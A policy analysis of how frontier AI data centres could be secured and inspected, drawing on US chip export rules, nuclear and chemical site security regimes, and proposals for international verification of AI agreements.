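An exporter normally applies for a licence to sell particular goods to a particular buyer. A validated end user (VEU) is a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters can ship to it without a new application each time. BIS already had a VEU programme for companies in China and India. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) extended it to data centres from 2 October 2024. Data centres were eligible in any country where exports of advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

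Besides its ownership and business, an applicant had to disclose:

- which controlled items it wanted, and why it needed them
- its ties to governments, armed forces and companies on US restricted lists
- its current and potential customers, unless the law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it
- its network design and service providers
- how much computing each intended use would take

The export application covered most of what the American state forms leave out. The applicant had to describe its physical security at each location, its rules on which employees could enter the building or log in, and its plans for cybersecurity, activity logging, staff security and incident reporting. A cloud provider had to explain how it identified its tenants and controlled their access. Every applicant needed a plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain.

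Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each request and considered whether the host government had given assurances about safe use. If they approved it, BIS sent a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions, which it tailored to the risk. A condition might limit the computing power that the operator could sell to certain foreign companies.

The operator then had to report every January and July on the chips in its inventory, when they arrived and who received them, how it was using the computing power, and what each customer was doing with it. It had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and it could move chips only to another of its own approved sites. BIS could suspend or revoke the approval.

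The programme's main weakness was that it set no minimum level of security. Applicants described their own measures and officials judged them case by case, which suits a small programme (BIS expected about ten applications) but gives builders little idea of what will be approved. Joining was also optional, but unlike a developer that turns down a Special Compute Zone, a buyer that stayed out still needed an ordinary licence, so the government kept its leverage.

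### What the AI Diffusion Rule added

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers: close allies were exempt from licensing, most other countries could expect approval, and countries such as China could expect refusal (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). The rule also exempted small orders, up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

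The rule split the data-centre programme into two kinds of status. A company based in the United States or a close ally could seek "universal" status, which let it build in many countries under one approval. Others could seek "national" status, which applied country by country and depended on an arrangement between the two governments. Companies in both groups had to follow detailed guidelines, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces.

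| | 2024 programme | Added in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Applicant describes its own plan | FedRAMP High plus nine further federal controls |
| Who checks it | US officials | An accredited outside assessor as well, every year |
| Chip records | Inventory at the approved site | Count for each facility across the whole corporate group, including lost, failed and resold chips |
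| Transport | Written notice of each shipment | Chain of custody from the supplier, with theft or tampering reported within 30 days |
| Staff | Applicant describes its access rules | Exclusion of people who have worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country |
| Model weights | Not listed | Dedicated storage devices and limits on how fast data can leave |

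The physical requirements included a ban on windows in the server core, and either a constant guard patrol or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response. One of the nine extra controls calls for testers to try to get past the building's physical defences.

The rules for weights went well beyond FedRAMP. They applied to the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. The operator had to set a maximum data rate for every interface that could reach the weights. If that rate would let someone extract the whole model within six months, the interface had to be narrow and reviewed, such as a service that returns only the model's answers. For a one-terabyte model, the limit is about 63 kilobytes a second. An ordinary one-gigabit office connection is some 2,000 times faster, so researchers could no longer have accessed the weights as a file on a shared drive.

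The rule also let an American company with universal status place at most 50% of its AI computing power outside the United States, 25% outside the United States and its close allies, and 7% in any single country outside that group. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could therefore have put at most 140,000 of them in the United Arab Emirates, or about 140 MW of IT load by the rule of thumb for late 2026. To run a gigawatt there, it would have needed about 14 million H100-equivalents worldwide, nearly ten times the computing power of Colossus 2.

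Even within those limits, an approved operator needed separate permission to train one of the most powerful closed models outside the United States and its close allies. BIS was willing to let secure foreign sites run frontier models for users, but it wanted training to stay in the United States or allied countries. The guidelines are therefore a weaker precedent for a frontier AI data centre abroad than their detail suggests.

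### Withdrawal, and the rule of November 2026

No data centre had to meet these standards. Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, but the paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting were due to apply only from 15 January 2026, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which reproduces the opening of the rule. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials had called the requirements "burdensome", according to the research firm Kharon.

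The guidelines were still in the official rulebook in August 2026, because a press release does not remove a regulation. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but had withdrawn it by the end of March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. For a year and a half, companies had to plan around security terms that were still in the regulations but that nobody enforced.

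BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. The new rule therefore requires exporters to get a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

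Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which would use less than 1% of the power of a 100 MW site. A data centre operator can hardly know whether a Chinese customer is over the threshold without metering each customer's computing and knowing who owns the customer. BIS requires careful checks on ownership.

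The new rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS has therefore kept some disclosure for these companies but dropped the security conditions. Gayed (2026) says in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that the rule also deleted the data-centre VEU framework. If so, security terms for foreign sites now depend on what BIS writes into individual licences.

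### Terms in the Gulf

The largest individual approvals with known conditions are for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restores the older licence requirement for a group of countries that includes both. In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised chip sales to G42 and to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

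| Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| G42 and Humain may each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips | Published by the Commerce Department, November 2025 |
| Both must meet security and reporting requirements | Published by the Commerce Department, without details |
| The UAE will bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and guard against diversion | Published by the White House, May 2025 |
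| Microsoft may ship the equivalent of 60,400 older A100 chips to the UAE, under stricter safeguards | Published by Microsoft, November 2025, without the text of the safeguards |
| The UAE may import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Reported by Reuters as a preliminary deal, May 2025 |
| The UAE will match chip purchases with investment in the United States | Reported by Bloomberg, October 2025 |

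If a GB300 uses about as much power as a GB200, 35,000 of them need around 70 MW, while the reported 500,000 a year would need a gigawatt, so the published approvals are much smaller than the reported deal. If the report is right, the investment term would help the American economy but would not make a site in Abu Dhabi more secure.

The published terms show that security and reporting conditions exist, but they don't specify whether G42 has to meet FedRAMP High, whether it must name its customers, or how often inspectors can visit. This is normal, because US law generally keeps export licences confidential. The VEU programme was more open. BIS published each approved company's name, the items it could receive and the addresses where it could use them. A Gulf resident, or a member of Congress without access to the licence file, would learn more from an entry on that list than from the November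 2025 announcement.

Such conditions also do not protect a Gulf site from every threat, since guard patrols cannot stop an Iranian drone.

### How an inspector would check the chips

An on-site review only helps if the inspector can tell whether the right chips are there. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a procedure that either BIS or an accredited private auditor could follow:

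1. Before the visit, the company sends the export licence, its statement of what the chips are for, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping and receiving records. It also names the people who will meet the inspectors and supplies their credentials.
2. On arrival, the inspectors check those people's credentials against the list.
3. They compare the number of chips with the figure BIS holds, and read the serial numbers on a random sample. They also look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works.
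4. They take photographs that record the time and place, along with screenshots of the matching inventory records.
5. They write a report on what they checked, any discrepancies, the company's explanations, and what should happen next. BIS keeps it for later inspections and licence renewals.

The sample can be fairly small. Suppose a company has secretly sold 5% of its 35,000 chips. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random, the chance that all 60 chips are present is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. To detect a 1% loss with the same confidence, they would need to check about 300. The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves and spread the sample across the racks, because a thief is likely to take whole servers.

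This calculation assumes that a chip with the right serial number is the right chip. US prosecutors say that in one case smugglers deceived inspectors with dummy servers that carried copied labels, while the real servers were already in China. This risk is the reason for the credential checks and the working test. For doubtful cases, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger check that a fake with a copied label would not pass. The inspector switches a chip on and has it prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

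The procedure also needs a reliable list to check against. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many should be in the building today. The VEU reports would have supplied the latter figure. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, so a licence has to require them specifically.

Inspections take a lot of staff time, and Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and burdened with outdated technology. They would reserve inspections for high-risk sites and use checks that need less staff time and money at other sites. For example, BIS could ask a company to send in a few randomly chosen chips within a day or two, or watch a live video tour that an auditor directs.

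Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known place could also show roughly where the chip is. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, which is very little compared with the value of the chips. Someone who controls one of the servers could fake the result, and the method cannot track chips in a warehouse or on a ship. But it would give inspectors a good idea of where to go first. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks of some kind on exported AI chips.

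### After delivery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the most leverage before the chips ship. Once they are running in Abu Dhabi, US officials cannot switch them off or collect them without the host country's help. Cutting off spare parts would achieve little, because few chips need replacing. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a buyer with 35,000 chips would lose about 160 a year.

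The threat to withhold the next order is much stronger. If the Abu Dhabi campus uses its full 5 gigawatts and loses the usual share to cooling, it will need about 1.8 million GB200-class chips. G42's published allowance is 2% of that. A buyer that still needs most of its chips has good reason to pass inspections, and BIS can preserve that incentive by approving chips in batches and checking each batch before releasing the next. This leverage weakens as the campus fills, although an operator that wants to stay near the frontier will soon need a newer generation of chips.

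The November rule also extends BIS's legal authority beyond the delivery of the chips. If a data centre later starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that company had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which again would deter only a company that wants more American chips.

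Strict conditions may also push buyers to other suppliers. Gayed argues that the Diffusion Rule pushed friendly governments towards non-American hardware. However, buyers still have few alternatives for frontier training. Chips made abroad with American technology generally fall under the same export law, which leaves mainly Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose site at Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2. The Diffusion Rule would also have required approved operators to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, so any operator that later switched to Chinese hardware would have had to start again.

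Under the 2024 programme, conditions tied to particular items lapsed if those items no longer needed a licence for their destination. A later administration could therefore release a site from those conditions by relaxing the export rules, without reviewing the site's security.

### What would work at home

An American developer that buys chips for a site in Texas needs no export approval, so BIS has no equivalent leverage over it. The Diffusion Rule might have affected some domestic sites indirectly. BIS could not have applied the 50% limit without knowing how many chips a company had in the United States, and the security guidelines refer to the operator's data centres without exempting domestic ones. An American cloud company that wanted universal status for its foreign sites would probably have had to disclose its domestic chips too, and perhaps secure them to the same standard.

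A regulator could reuse most of the paperwork in a domestic lease or licence with few changes, including the VEU application, the twice-yearly report on chips and customers, and the annual outside assessment. Inspections would be easier to run in the United States than abroad, since inspectors would not need a foreign government's cooperation. (Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that their methods could one day help to monitor international agreements on AI.) Limits on how much computing power a company may keep in one country would make no sense domestically, and whether a domestic authority may impose the other conditions depends on US law.

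The timing of export conditions is also worth copying. They apply when the chips ship, and a domestic authority could get a similar effect by requiring a second approval before the operator installs the chips. If that approval were part of a lease or an operating licence, the authority, unlike BIS, would also keep its leverage over the operator after the last chip arrived.

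## Nuclear and chemical sites: security plans as a condition of operating

Nuclear regulators normally require an approval after construction but before the dangerous activity begins. An American company may build a reactor, but it cannot load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that the plant matches its licence, and it needs a working security plan before the fuel arrives. Chemical plants were under looser rules from 2007 to 2023. They had to tell the government what they stored, and the riskiest few thousand had to write security plans and let inspectors check them. Both regimes combined disclosure, inspection and security at the same site. The nuclear regime has lasted for decades, while the chemical one took years to get going and ended when Congress let its legal authority expire.

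### One licence with a check before fuel

Older American reactors needed a construction permit and later a separate operating licence, so a company could finish a plant and then spend years arguing about whether it could run. The combined licence, under Part 52 of the NRC's rules, allows a company to build a plant and then operate it if the plant passes a list of checks attached to the licence. Most of the argument therefore takes place before construction.

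Each check specifies a design feature, how the company must verify it (by inspection, test or analysis), and the result it must get. Most checks come from the reactor model's certified design, which the NRC approves in public and which several plants can share. The rest are specific to the site. Some checks concern security. For example, the reactor design used at Vogtle, in Georgia, must have bullet-resistant walls and doors around the control room and alarm stations.

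The process, as NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)* describes it, runs like this:

1. The company builds "at its own risk", in the words of the regulation on eCFR, the government's online rulebook. It does not have to wait for the NRC to accept one part before starting the next.
2. It carries out each check and notifies the NRC of the result. NRC inspectors examine the work on site, staff review the notices, and the NRC publishes which checks are complete. If the company later learns something that undermines a result, it has to report that too.
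3. At least 270 days before it plans to load fuel, it tells the NRC the date. By 225 days before, it must explain how it will finish any remaining checks.
4. The NRC publishes a notice, and people whose interests the plant may affect have 60 days to ask for a hearing. They must show that the plant fails or will fail a criterion, and that the failure would endanger the public. NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors* calls this a "very narrow opportunity".
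5. Once the company reports that every check is complete, the NRC decides whether the plant meets all the criteria. The company cannot operate it before then.

The company knows from the start what it will have to prove, but the NRC can still refuse permission to operate once the plant is built. The company builds at its own risk, so it must pay to remove anything that doesn't match the design.

### Vogtle Unit 3

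Vogtle Unit 3 was the first reactor to complete this process.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2008 | Southern Nuclear applies for a combined licence |
| February 2012 | The NRC grants it |
| March 2013 | Builders pour the first concrete for the reactor building |
| 3 August 2022 | The NRC finds that the plant meets all the acceptance criteria |
| October 2022 | Southern Nuclear loads the fuel |
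| 31 July 2023 | The plant enters commercial operation |

The NRC based its finding mainly on the company's notices and its own inspections of the related work, according to NRC (2022). In other words, the company did the testing and the regulator checked it. The site visits mattered. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that builders had run some safety-related cables too close to others, a mistake that nobody could have spotted from the drawings. (International nuclear inspectors also compare drawings with buildings, for a different purpose.)

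Vogtle Units 3 and 4 also went far over budget, together costing about $35 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion, and Unit 3 opened some seven years late. A gigawatt of AI data centre would cost slightly more than $35 billion at Epoch AI's rates. The acceptance criteria don't deserve most of the blame for the overrun. Builders started before the detailed design was finished, prefabricated parts arrived late or faulty, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, went bankrupt in 2017. But a long list of criteria slows every design change and every piece of rework, because the company has to document each one and the NRC has to review it.

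The process may get easier with practice. When the NRC cleared Unit 4 on 28 July 2023, its reactor chief said the work had benefited from lessons learned on Unit 3 (NRC, 2023).

### Security plans and mock attacks

Part 73 of the NRC's rules requires a power plant to have an NRC-approved security plan covering physical security, guard training, the response to an attack, and cybersecurity. The plant must put the plan into effect before fuel enters the protected area. The measures must be able to defeat the "design basis threat", an attacker with specified equipment and tactics. Power plants must guard against sabotage. Two factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also guard against theft, so they are a closer match for a site that holds model weights.

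A nuclear plant's reactor design is mostly public, but its security plan is not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats the plan's details, such as where guards are stationed, as "safeguards information", which is unclassified but restricted to people with a need to know and a background check. This practical form of tiered disclosure has lasted through decades of local opposition to nuclear plants.

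Outsiders still get some idea of how well security works. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* has a public version with totals and a restricted one with details. In 2025 the NRC made 64 findings in 162 security inspections at power plants and the two uranium factories, and rated nearly all of them as having very low significance. For more serious findings at a power plant, the NRC publishes the plant's name but keeps the weakness secret.

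Every three years the NRC also stages a mock attack at each site. Inspectors tour the plant, rehearse attacks on a model of it, and write scenarios aimed at its likely weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards tries to stop it while the normal guard force keeps protecting the plant.

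The NRC ran 33 of these exercises in 2025. The guards performed effectively in 30, marginally in one and ineffectively in two. No year since 2018 has had more than two ineffective exercises. This is decent evidence that most plants can carry out their plans, because the NRC chose the scenarios and the guards could lose. It's less clear what happens when they do lose. Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led only to a "Green" finding, the least serious grade, and the public report doesn't name the plants.

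The cybersecurity result may be the most useful one for AI. The NRC completed 26 cybersecurity inspections at power plants in 2025, and these accounted for 41 of the 61 findings there, although the plants had decades of experience with physical security.

### What the NRC is relaxing

The NRC is now cutting back much of this system. In April 2026 its commissioners voted that the agency would stop running the mock attacks itself after 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Each plant will run its own exercise while the NRC watches. The NRC will still choose the target, but the plant will help plan the attack, and nobody will label the result "effective" or "ineffective". Routine security inspections will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Cybersecurity inspections, which find the most problems, will happen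 every three years instead of every two.

An NRC official told Nuclear News that the scenarios will be more realistic because plant operators know their own buildings best, and that dropping the labels will help both sides concentrate on learning. That may be true, but a company that helps plan a mock attack on its own plant has a reason to prefer one its guards can defeat. Without the labels, Congress will also find it harder to see whether performance is getting worse.

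In June the NRC proposed broader changes to its security and drug-testing rules that would replace detailed requirements with performance goals. NRC (2026) estimates that the changes would save $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for industry. That is about half a million dollars a year for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) argues that the aim is simply to save owners money and that plants would become easier to attack. The NRC, however, quotes its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the old rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". The rule was apparently still a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major reactor change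 that the NRC had finalised under the president's 2025 order to reform the agency.

### How the chemical programme worked

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains the process in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015).

DHS listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon. A site that reached a threshold had to fill in an online form giving its location, its chemicals and how much it held. DHS then estimated what terrorists could do by releasing the chemicals on site, stealing them, or tampering with a shipment.

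DHS told about four-fifths of sites that they were not high-risk and had nothing more to do. It put the rest into four tiers, with tier 1 the highest risk. These sites assessed their own weaknesses and wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fences, access control, staff vetting and cybersecurity. The standards set a level of protection to match the risk, and each site chose how to reach it. DHS reviewed the plan and inspected the site before approving the plan, and later returned to check whether the site was following it.

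Unlike a reactor, a chemical plant could keep operating while it waited for approval of its security plan. If it broke the rules and ignored an order to comply, DHS could fine it up to $25,000 a day or order it to stop operating.

The programme sorted a very large number of sites:

| Year | Sites that DHS had screened or counted | High-risk sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 40,000 | About 4,400 |
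| 2015 | About 37,000 | About 2,900 |
| 2018 | 29,195, under a new scoring method | 3,500 |
| 2023 | About 45,000 | About 3,200 |

The rows are not quite comparable, since the last row covers every US site with hazardous chemicals. But they do show that a short form let DHS avoid requiring security plans from most sites. An AI rule could similarly require a brief report from every large data centre and a security plan only from those able to train frontier models.

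### What the auditors found

DHS was slow to approve security plans in the early years. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Caldwell, 2013), testimony from a GAO director, reports spending of about $442 million from fiscal 2007 to 2012. DHS approved 18 plans in the second half of 2012, while about 3,120 were waiting. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken more than 80 years. DHS expected to speed up to 30 or 40 plans a month, but even then the backlog would have taken seven to nine years to clear.

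In a leaked memo, the programme's director had blamed an overcomplicated review process and a failure to hire people with the right skills. At one stage, reviewers looked at pieces of thousands of plans one after another, then sent everything to one person for a quality check. DHS fixed this by having physical, cyber and chemical specialists review each plan at the same time. By April 2015 about 900 plans were left, and by 2019 GAO reported that the backlog was gone. Compliance inspections did not start until September 2013, six years after the programme began.

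Many of the reports were also wrong. Sites with toxic chemicals had to calculate how far a dangerous cloud could spread, and DHS used the distance to decide which sites were high-risk. From a sample, GAO estimated that 44% of these sites had misreported it. One site reported 0.9 miles instead of 2.4, which understated the area in danger by a factor of about seven. DHS did not verify the figures of sites it had classed as low-risk, so a site that underestimated its danger could escape the programme by mistake.

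Some sites never reported. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser business in the town of West, Texas, killing at least 14 people and injuring more than 200. The company had not told DHS about its stock. DHS then compared its list of sites with the Environmental Protection Agency's and wrote to about 3,300 sites. Of these, 1,056 should have reported, but DHS rated only 24 of them high-risk. The comparison could not find sites missing from both lists.

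Approval did not guarantee that a site would carry out its plan. Of the 69 sites DHS had inspected by February 2015, 34 had missed at least one deadline for a measure they had promised. DHS had no written procedure for handling missed deadlines, and the extra time it allowed varied from site to site.

The programme's effect on safety is unclear. DHS said that sites increased their security measures by almost 60%, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. But a site can add measures, such as cameras, without becoming much harder to rob. In 2018 GAO found that DHS was not evaluating how much its inspections had reduced the sites' vulnerability.

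### After the lapse in July 2023

Congress had only authorised the programme for limited periods. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but the Senate did not act and the authority expired within days, according to the trade association SOCMA (2023). The industry had wanted the renewal. After the expiry, about 3,300 high-risk sites no longer had to follow the rules.

According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, DHS can no longer make sites report their chemicals, so it does not know which sites are high-risk. It also cannot inspect sites or enforce their security plans. Owners decide for themselves how much security they need. The old inspection data is no longer in a form that auditors can readily use.

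Companies and officials said the worst loss was staff vetting. The programme had been checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, and found 13 matches over its lifetime. It cost the government about $500,000 a year, which works out to roughly $300,000 per match. That seems cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack. Companies cannot run these checks because they have no access to the list. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

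Voluntary help has shrunk as well. CISA, the DHS agency in charge, had 214 people working on chemical security at the end of fiscal 2024 and 52 a year later, and it has cut most of its site visits.

Soon after the lapse, the homeland security secretary said the risk "increases by the day", according to FOX 4's *US government eager to renew powers to keep dangerous chemicals*. Nearly three years later, CISA had not assessed the lapse's effect on security. Attacks on chemical plants are rare anyway, so the lack of a known disaster does not prove that the rules were useless, but supporters of the programme have little evidence to show a sceptical senator.

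An AI regime should therefore have no expiry date, or at least put its duties in something that outlasts the statute, such as a lease. A permanent law would not fully protect those duties, because a regulator can relax its rules while keeping all its legal authority, as the NRC is doing with its security rules.

### Building in months instead of years

Vogtle Unit 3 took ten and a half years to go from licence to permission to load fuel. OpenAI had the first phase of its Abilene data centre running in 13 months. The 270-day notice before fuel loading would alone take up about two-thirds of those 13 months.

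A data centre is much simpler than a reactor and would need far fewer checks. An AI regulator could also adopt the nuclear practice of certifying a standard design. Developers often build the same hall many times, so the regulator could review the plans once and then check only that each new building matched them. It would have to review updated designs, though, because a hall's power, cooling and floor loads change with each generation of chips.

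Building at one's own risk also suits data centres well. The developer could start building on the first day if it knew the criteria, and the inspector would visit while the walls were still open. The licence might allow cables to enter the server hall at only two marked points, and the inspector would check the finished hall against the drawing before anyone installed a rack.

The main risk is a delayed decision once the building is finished and the chips are ready to run. A lapse in government funding stopped the NRC's routine security inspections for six weeks in late 2025. A delay of that length would cost a 100 MW data centre about $65 million, based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of about $1.5 million a day, and a gigawatt site perhaps ten times that. A regulator that can stop a site from operating needs a deadline for its decisions and inspectors who can work through a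 government shutdown. It could also allow limited operation while a decision is pending, as the NRC can during a hearing.

A backlog of security plans like the one for chemical sites is less likely for AI data centres, because DHS had thousands of chemical plans to read and a threshold covering only data centres used for frontier training would produce far fewer.

### Chips that change and weights that copy

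A reactor's acceptance criteria stop being legal requirements once the NRC finds that the reactor meets them. This makes sense for a machine that will run for decades with much the same core and containment. But an AI data centre may replace most of its chips after four or five years, and the new chips can multiply its computing power without any change to the building, so a single inspection at opening would soon be out of date.

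The chemical rules handled change better. A site that made a material change to its operations had to report again within 60 days, and DHS could move it to another tier. An AI licence could require the same whenever an operator installed a new generation of chips. The computing threshold would also need regular updates. DHS did not revise its list of 322 chemicals between 2007 and 2015, which did little harm because the hazards of a given chemical stay the same. A computing threshold left unchanged for eight years would end up covering sites far from the frontier.

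Model weights are the hardest part to fit into either regime. An inspector can detect the theft of uranium or ammonium nitrate by weighing what remains, but an inventory wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original stays in place. Threshold quantities don't help either, since a single copy is as dangerous as many.

Reactor fuel also arrives by truck and can be stopped at the gate. Model weights can arrive over a network or be created on site during training, so there is no physical delivery to stop. The nearest equivalent is to withhold permission for the training run. Even then, a licence for one site protects only the copies there, unless its conditions apply wherever the model is held, as Biden's lease terms apparently would have.

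Mock attacks carry over to data centres much more easily. A regulator could put a dummy file of the same size where the real weights would be and hire a team to steal it through the network, an employee or a physical break-in. This would reveal more about the site's security than a written plan, particularly if the operator did not choose the method of attack.

### Finding the inspectors

The NRC has regulated reactors since 1975 and can borrow soldiers to design its mock attacks. DHS started its chemical programme with a new law and few experts. An AI regulator would start in much the same position as DHS. It would need people who understand chip hardware, cluster networks, insider threats and foreign intelligence services. Most of the hardware and network experts work for the companies it would regulate, at salaries the government cannot match.

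There are fewer frontier data centres than chemical sites, so a few dozen good inspectors might be enough, whereas DHS needed hundreds of staff. The regulator could also use accredited outside assessors, as FedRAMP does, and keep its own experts for mock attacks and disputes between assessors and operators.

Staff vetting would have to stay with the government. A terrorist watchlist is the wrong tool for finding an engineer who works for a foreign intelligence service, and most of the information that might identify one is classified. Companies could submit names, as chemical plants did, but an intelligence or counterintelligence agency would have to run the checks. The checks would probably cost more per person than the chemical programme's did, because looking for foreign ties takes longer than matching a name and date of birth against a list.

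## Proposals to build new data centres under international inspection

Rival states need more than domestic inspection, because a national regulator works for the government that made the rules. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to see inside the other's data centres, because neither would trust the other's regulator.

Two American groups have described how new data centres might be built under international inspection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), published a draft agreement in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called Plan A in July 2026. Some of the equipment these proposals depend on does not exist yet, but much of the inspection of a new site needs only drawings, meters, seals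 and people who know what to look for.

### Why rivals would want to watch construction

A state that holds back its own AI while a rival carries on could end up at a strategic disadvantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may therefore refuse any limit they cannot check. Satellites can show roughly how large a site is, but a data hall used to answer users' questions looks much the same from above as one used to train a forbidden model.

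A government that keeps its promises also gains from inspection, because a rival that wrongly suspects it of cheating may start cheating in response.

Computing power is well suited to inspection because inspectors can count it and a few companies own most of it. An advisory brief by the United Nations (2025) lists what inspectors could check now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much goes to training. Preparing for these checks is cheapest during construction, when builders can leave room for monitoring equipment. Without that room, installing the equipment later would mean shutting down a hall.

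### A halt or a slower race

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous advances in AI while leaving today's useful applications alone. The agreement would limit the total operations used in a training run and gather chips in monitored sites. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A better method for training one model across many small, scattered sites might be banned for making verification harder, since monitoring large sites would then matter less.

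The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, in the form of a story, a deal called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments slow AI down without stopping it and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres called "whitesites", which each side can send auditors to inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate.

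Under MIRI's draft, there would be little reason to build another frontier AI data centre, and a new site would mostly run existing models. In the Plan A scenario, construction continues very rapidly, and the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly 135 times the computing power of Colossus 2. If the deal then collapsed, both governments would have far more computing power to race with than before. Plan A relies on deterrence to address this risk, with each side able to destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own.

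Whitesites would also be very secure. Alexander describes network limits so tight that copying a model out would take decades, and guards who search people for USB drives. For the theft of a one-terabyte model to take 20 years, the limit would have to be about 1.6 kilobytes a second, about 40 times stricter than the six-month limit in the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule. A site that serves users sends out much more than that, so the limit presumably applies only to unchecked traffic.

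### What the 98.5% figure measures

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and its manufacturer TSMC. Once the chips are in whitesites, he writes, the United States can be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of China's chips.

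The plan's supplement on covert projects defines the estimate differently. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 98.5% figure seems to come from subtracting the top of that range from 100% and rounding.

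The 1.4% figure is a share of the world's computing, so the missing share of China's computing would be larger. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, 1.4% is 2.8 million, nearly twice the total at Colossus 2. If China owned a fifth of the world total, those 2.8 million would be 7% of its chips, and American auditors could account for the other 93%.

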